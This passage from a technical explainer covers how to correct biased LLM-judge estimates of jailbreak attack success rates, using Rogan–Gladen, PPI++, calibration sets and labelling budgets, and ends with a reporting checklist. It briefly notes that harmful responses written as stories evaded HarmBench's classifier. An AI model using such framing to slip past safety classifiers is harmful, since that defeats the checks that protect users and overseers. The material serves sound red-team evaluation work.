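θ = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The tester runs the judge on all the responses to get the ASR, and people label a calibration set. In that set, the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged is the estimated TPR, and the share of harmless ones that it flagged is the estimated FPR. Subtracting the FPR from the ASR removes the rate at which the judge would flag a perfectly safe model's responses, and dividing by TPR − FPR (Youden's J) undoes the shrinkage. For the judge in the first invented table, this gives (0.45 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.40, which is the true rate. Unlike scaling by precision, the formula also accounts for the successes that the judge missed.

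The next table applies it to the earlier example in which model A is more vulnerable but has the lower measured ASR.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ASR | 0.245 | 0.270 | −0.025 |
| Corrected with each model's own TPR and FPR | 0.300 | 0.200 | +0.100 |
| Corrected with averaged rates (TPR 0.825, FPR 0.075) | 0.227 | 0.260 | −0.033 |

With each model's own error rates, the formula recovers the true rates exactly. With averaged rates, the models stay in the wrong order and the false gap grows. No shared pair of rates could have fixed the order, because the FPR cancels when one corrected rate is subtracted from the other:

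corrected gap = (ASR_A − ASR_B) / J

As long as J is positive, correcting both groups with the same calibration set can change the size of the measured gap between them but not its sign.

Real calibration sets are small, so the estimated TPR and FPR are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate for *n* judged responses and a separate calibration set with *m*₁ harmful and *m*₀ harmless responses:

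variance = [ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

Dividing the variance by J² makes the standard error grow as 1/J. In one experiment in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), J was 0.44, and at that value a one-point error in the ASR moves the corrected rate by 2.3 points.

With very few labels, the formula can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it had only three labelled examples of a missing item, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The study kept its uncorrected rates as the main result.

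### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need the TPR or FPR. The tester measures the judge's signed error on a random sample of responses that people have labelled, and subtracts it from the judge's rate on the rest. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge's labels count. If H is the share of the labelled sample that people called harmful, the estimate is

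θ = H + λ × (ASR on the unlabelled responses − ASR on the labelled sample)

The estimate uses only the human labels when λ = 0 and is plain PPI when λ = 1. Suppose people label 200 of model A's responses and call 31% of them harmful, while the judge flags 26% of the same 200 and 24.5% of another 1,000 that are unlabelled. The labelled sample seems to contain a slightly higher share of harmful responses than the unlabelled one, so the estimate should be a little below 31%. Plain PPI gives 29.5%, and a λ of 0.61 gives 30.1%.

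The best λ makes the variance as small as possible. For *m* labelled and *n* unlabelled responses with yes-or-no labels, the formula that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* can be written as

λ = n/(n + m) × θ(1 − θ)J / [ASR(1 − ASR)]

When a judge's J is near zero, λ is also near zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimator instead divides by the small J.

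The next table compares the methods on the reversal example, with 200 human-labelled responses and 1,000 others for each model. The true gap is 10 points.

| Method | Expected gap | Typical 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels, uncorrected | −2.5 points | ±3.8 |
| Human labels only | +10 points | ±8.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own rates | +10 points | ±9.6 |
| Plain PPI, each model's own sample | +10 points | ±7.4 |
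| PPI++, each model's own sample | +10 points | ±6.3 |

Rogan–Gladen often does worse than ignoring the judge, as it does here. Lee and colleagues compare their correction, given unlimited judge labels, with spending the same human labels directly on the test responses. When the judge is equally good on harmful and harmless responses, their condition implies that the correction does better only if J is at least 0.71 at a true rate of 50%, or about 0.92 at a true rate of 5%. None of the seven judges they tried on a chatbot-preference benchmark met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did so on an easier benchmark.

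Chen and colleagues prove that plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as plain PPI. But when a model is well defended, even PPI++ only slightly reduces the number of human labels needed. With a TPR of 0.90, an FPR of 0.05 and unlimited judge labels, PPI++ needs 72% fewer human labels than human labeling alone for the same precision if the true rate of harmful responses is 30%, but only 13% fewer if it is 1%. At such low rates most flags are false alarms, so the judge's labels carry little information about how many responses are harmful.

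### Reusing a calibration set

Labelling a new sample for every model and attack is expensive, and a tester may already have labelled responses from an earlier study. Lee and colleagues state that reusing these responses with Rogan–Gladen requires the judge's TPR and FPR to be the same in the calibration set as in the test. The share of harmful responses can differ between the two.

This freedom is useful because labelled collections often contain a far higher share of harmful responses than a real test. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, half the calibration set is harmful, and the test's true rate is 5%. The judge's ASR on the test is 9.25%, which Rogan–Gladen corrects to 5%. The judge's signed error is −2.5 points on the calibration set but +4.25 points on the test, so plain PPI, which subtracts the calibration error, moves the estimate the wrong way, to 11.75%. In simulations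 by Lee and colleagues, Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased as the calibration set's true rate varied from 25% to 75%, while PPI did not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* found the same weakness in its own method, which was off by as much as 14 points when the two true rates differed, while Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.7 points.

The condition is much harder to defend when the groups differ in style. Lee and colleagues justify it by pointing out that testers normally use the same judge and instructions for both datasets, but this is the shared-judge defence again and has the same gap. They acknowledge this in their limitations, listing response length, style and prompt type as factors that could break the condition. They suggest estimating the error rates separately for, say, short and long responses, correcting each set and then combining the results.

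A tester comparing a role-play attack with a plain one can use the same calibration set for both only if the judge's TPR and FPR are the same on each. HarmBench's classifier missed far more harmful responses when they were written as stories, so a calibration set of plain answers could not be trusted to correct the role-play results.

### A correction that made the ranking worse

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared calibration set can fail on real data, though the data concern correct answers rather than harm. Two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Fiedler used the benchmark's answer key to compare every estimate with the true gap between the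 two models.

A random third of the questions formed the calibration set. For the shared correction, Fiedler used labels only from Qwen's answers, to imitate a tester who has labels for an existing model and wants to evaluate a new one. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
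| True gap | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge labels, uncorrected | −12.7 [−17.3, −7.9] | −4.6 [−7.8, −1.6] |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | −33.0 [−49.3, −19.4] | −8.9 [−15.6, −3.0] |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own rates | −0.2 [−63.5, +52.8] | −3.7 [−17.6, +8.1] |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared correction | +14.9 [+5.9, +23.7] | −0.9 [−8.4, +5.9] |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 [+9.0, +19.5] | −0.7 [−5.0, +3.4] |

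Gemma was the better model in biology, but the judge scored Qwen higher, and the shared correction almost tripled Qwen's apparent lead. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The shared correction divides the measured gap of −12.7 by Qwen's J, which gives about −33.

Fiedler derives the general bias when a tester corrects group A with group B's error rates. In the terms used here, it is

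bias = [(1 − θ_A) × (FPR_A − FPR_B) + θ_A × (TPR_A − TPR_B)] / J_B

The expression in square brackets is the false gap that unequal error creates between two groups with the same true rate. Sharing a calibration set divides this gap by J, so if J is 0.38, the gap becomes 2.6 times as large. Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid this problem. Plain PPI with one shared calibration set subtracts the same number from both groups, which leaves the measured gap unchanged. For the estimate to be unbiased for a group with a different true rate, λ must equal 1/J, which turns PPI++ into Rogan–Gladen.

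Giving each model its own calibration labels removed the false confidence, but Gemma's J was so low that the Rogan–Gladen interval covered almost every possible result. PPI++ got the direction of the gap right, but both of its biology intervals were entirely above the true value.

An unlucky split of the questions probably explains most of that overshoot. The published error rates are consistent with a calibration set of 239 questions on which Gemma got 193 right and Qwen 163, a gap of 12.6 points, compared with 4.8 on the test questions. PPI++ starts from the labelled sample and gives a poor judge little weight, so it could not correct for the larger gap. PPI++ gave nearly the same estimates with the second judge, Gemma 4 31B, but if that run used the same split, the agreement isn't independent evidence of a flaw in the method.

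### Checking whether the error rates match

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference, before sharing a calibration set. In biology the difference was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, which is a clear warning. A low J for either model is also a warning, even if the two values are equal.

Passing this check is weak reassurance. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero (−0.25 to +0.02), yet the shared correction still produced a confident lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore calls an interval that includes zero necessary but not sufficient.

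The check also misses equal rises in the TPR and FPR, because they leave J unchanged. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example of two equally vulnerable systems, J is 0.6 for both, so no number of labels would make the check fail, and the shared correction would widen the false gap from 14 points to 23. A tester should therefore compare the TPR and the FPR separately. Fiedler's reporting checklist includes both rates, along with J.

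Checking any of these quantities requires labels from every group, which offsets part of the labeling saved by sharing. Fiedler suggests that the saving comes later, once a tester has established that a judge's error rates are stable across a particular set of models.

### High pooled accuracy with uneven errors

Crayton studied the same problem with responses grouped by prompt. Six models answered 180 questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and then received a follow-up message. The message either neutrally asked the model to reconsider or put pressure on it, for example by expressing confidence that it knew the answer. An automatic scorer, which used rules and a language model for ambiguous cases, recorded whether each response made an unsupported claim. The reference raters were also language models, so these results show how far the scorer departed from other automatic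 ratings, not from human judgement.

In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had a pooled F1 of 0.916, where 1 is perfect. Its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38) to 33.3% (7 of 21) across the six prompt conditions, but a test across all six could not rule out that the true rates were equal (p = 0.105).

The stronger evidence comes from a second sample, in which a reference rater labelled responses from the same 300 model-question pairs under each of four prompts. In the scorer's labels, the message expressing confidence raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over the neutral message. In the reference rater's labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval from −3.2 to +7.8. The scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points, with an interval (1.3 to 12.8) that excludes zero. Two other effects kept their direction in the reference rater's labels. One shrank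 from 11.3 points to 7.0, and the other barely changed, from −16.3 to −16.7.

Crayton then tried to correct the 11.3-point effect with Rogan–Gladen, using separate error rates from 48 labelled responses per condition. The false positive rate was 4.0% after the neutral message and 17.9% after the pressure message, and there were no false negatives in either sample. The corrected rates were 37.2% and 40.3%, a difference of 3.2 points before rounding. The correction moved the estimate towards the reference value of 7.0 but overshot it, and the interval, from −14.6 to +19.7, was too wide to support a conclusion. Crayton got a usable answer by labelling the 300 pairs directly.

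### How many labels a comparison needs

Crayton calculates that detecting a 10-point difference in FPR, at rates of around 20% to 30%, takes about 292 reference-negative (harmless) responses per group. If 40% of responses are harmful, about 490 per group must be labelled to get that many. Detecting a difference between 2.6% and 33.3% takes about 20 harmless responses per group.

The same arithmetic applies to any two proportions, so about 290 randomly chosen responses per group would also be enough to detect a true gap between success rates of 20% and 30% using human labels alone. A tester who only wants to know which of two attacks is stronger may therefore do better to estimate the gap itself than to establish first that the judge's errors are equal. Crayton recommends starting with a paired sample large enough to determine which attack is stronger, and collecting more calibration labels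 only if a correction still seems necessary.

Pairing means labelling both groups' responses to the same requests. Some requests are easier to refuse than others, so the two outcomes tend to rise and fall together, and that shared variation cancels out in the difference. If the correlation between them is 0.5 and their variances are similar, pairing halves the variance of the gap, so 100 labelled pairs give an estimate as precise as 200 unpaired responses from each group. Labelling is still a lot of work. Crayton's 300 pairs, under four prompts and with two raters, took 2,400 ratings. The method used to calculate the interval also has to keep the pairs together. The bootstrap can do this by recalculating the gap many times on random redraws of the requests, including all the responses to each request drawn.

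A random sample of a well-defended model's responses will contain few harmful ones. At a true rate of 5%, 300 labeled responses will include about 15 harmful ones, which leaves the TPR very uncertain. Lee and colleagues show that this uncertainty matters less when the rate is low, because misses then have little effect on it. Under their approximation, when the ASR is 10% and the judge's two error rates are equal, the best calibration set has nine harmless responses for every harmful one.

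A tester can find more harmful responses by labeling a larger share of those the judge flagged, but must also label some it didn't flag and weight the results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful. The judge flags 45 of them (a TPR of 90%) and 95 of the 950 harmless ones (an FPR of 10%), for a total of 140. People then label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses. They should find about 32 harmful responses in the first set and probably one or none in the second. Calculating the FPR from these 200 labels without weights gives about 41%, because flagged responses, including false alarms, are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting each flagged response by 1.4 (140/100) and each unflagged one by 8.6 (860/100) gives the correct 10%.

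The earlier formula, which adds up harmful responses among the flagged and the unflagged, estimates the true rate from the same sample as 0.14 × 0.32 + 0.86 × 0.006, or 5%. The second term is the uncertain one because each harmful response found among the 100 unflagged ones adds 0.86 percentage points to the estimate.

Testers who label only the flagged responses can miss a judge's failure completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored automated agents handling customers' transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A tester who labelled only flagged responses would have had nothing to label. The Rogan–Gladen correction would not have revealed the defects either, because it returns zero or less when the ASR is zero, whatever the TPR is.

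The labels must also use the same unit as the ASR. If a request counts as a success when the judge marks any of its 100 responses as harmful, error rates measured on single responses don't fit the formula. People would have to decide whether each sampled request produced at least one harmful response, which can mean reading all 100.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true rate, TPR and FPR together, keeping the two error rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. Mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, fell by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% in a version that lets the error rates vary with the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few labels. A tester comparing attacks would still need to set the ranges for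 each attack from its own labels, since ranges from another attack could bring back the bias that the correction is meant to remove.

### Why judge labels alone are not enough

Human labels are expensive, but a judge's bias cannot be estimated from a single ASR alone, because one measured number cannot determine three unknowns: the true rate, the TPR and the FPR. An ASR of 27% fits a true rate of 20% with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10, but it also fits a true rate of 30% with a TPR of 0.78 and an FPR of 0.05. Collecting more responses would measure the 27% more precisely but would not distinguish between these two cases.

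Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for pairwise comparisons in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* Analysts often try to remove a judge's preference for long answers by adding length to the statistical model that ranks the answers. But if each answer has its own unknown quality, raising the quality of every long answer and lowering the length preference by the same amount leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. The data therefore can't separate quality from length preference, and 26 times as many comparisons added no information. The software still returns a "debiased" score because it assumes that length and quality are unrelated.

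Favouritism towards a judge's own model family has the same problem. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a case with two model families in which a change in the models' scores exactly offsets a change in the judges' favouritism.

Xu and colleagues identify two ways to correct the comparison. One uses a small set of trusted labels, and the other shows the judge the same content in two styles, as the restyling experiments did for harm labels.

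### When the reference labels are wrong too

Every correction moves the judge's rate towards the rate in the reference labels. If the annotators make mistakes, the corrected gap converges on

true gap + (annotators' signed error on A − annotators' signed error on B)

This is the formula for judge bias with people in place of the judge. In the earlier hypothetical, both models give real help with 20% of requests, but model B also gives convincing fake answers to 40%. If annotators mistake a quarter of the fakes for real help, they will put model B at 30%. Rogan–Gladen and PPI++ would both produce a 10-point gap that doesn't exist, and more labels of the same quality would only narrow the interval around it.

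Human annotators, like the judge, are most likely to make unequal errors on responses that are fictional, technical, translated or partly garbled. High overall agreement between annotators can't rule this out because, like a high pooled F1, it can hide differences between groups. The tester should publish the annotators' agreement for each group and send a sample from the hardest group to someone with the right expertise.

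Crayton's study shows that small errors in the reference labels can change the measured effects. The two reference raters disagreed on only 4.75% of labels, but the second effect was 7.0 points using one rater's labels and 10.7 using the other's. Changing seven of the 600 labels behind the 2.3-point effect would erase it. If the reference rate in each condition could be wrong by five points, only the largest of the three effects would be sure to keep its direction.

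Some of this error is avoidable. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, which by the study's own account pulls the labels towards that verdict. Labels collected this way make the judge look more accurate than it is, probably most when annotators are unsure. *SARSteer* handled this well, since its annotators saw neither the judge's label nor whether the defence was active. Splitting its pooled error counts by defence would also have tested its claim about the improvement, without extra labelling.

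### Using a better judge instead

A more accurate judge lowers the largest bias that a comparison can have and raises J, which makes any later correction more precise. It requires no new human labels, because the tester can run the new judge on the responses that people have already labelled.

Crayton's data give some indication of how much this can help. When Claude Sonnet 5 rescored the 288 responses, agreement with the reference rater rose from 92.4% with the original scorer to 94.8%. The published counts show a larger improvement in the errors that affect comparisons. Signed error across the prompt conditions ranged from −4.2 to +14.6 points for the original scorer and from −2.1 to +6.3 for Claude. These figures are rough because each condition had only 48 responses. Claude was also one of the six models under test.

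Newer or larger judges aren't always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and several successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models. Among the Qwen3 judges, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a robust gain over the next smaller model. No MiniMax release brought a robust gain over the one before it. Stronger judges still favoured long answers and answers in a particular position, though less than weaker judges did. Asking the same judge repeatedly and combining its answers helped little when its errors were correlated.

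Removing the requests that are hard to judge would also raise measured accuracy, but the test would then cover less. So it is usually worth getting a better judge before paying for labels, though the tester still needs enough labels from each group to check whether the remaining errors are equal.

### A short reporting procedure

Fiedler and Crayton each end with a seven-point list, and Gao recommends publishing a judge's precision and recall on a human-labelled sample, along with a test against text written to fool it. For a comparison between two models, attacks or formats, their advice and the calculations above reduce to six steps:

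1. Before looking at the results, write down which two groups the comparison covers, what counts as success, and how many attempts each side gets. Keep the number of attempts equal.
2. Run both groups on the same requests. Draw a random sample of those requests, and have people label both groups' responses without seeing the judge's label or, where possible, which group a response came from. If the sample includes extra flagged responses, include unflagged ones as well and record the weights.
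3. Publish the hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for each group separately, with intervals for the TPR and FPR. Add the annotators' agreement for each group.
4. Report three versions of the gap side by side, from the judge's labels on all responses, from the human labels alone, and from PPI++ with each group's own labels. Calculate the intervals with all responses to the same request kept together.
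5. Use one calibration set for both groups only if labels from each of them show that the TPR and the FPR are both close. A similar J is not enough.
6. If the corrected interval includes zero, say that the order is unresolved, however clear the judge's own result looks. Repeat the check when the judge, its instructions, the target models or the attacks change.
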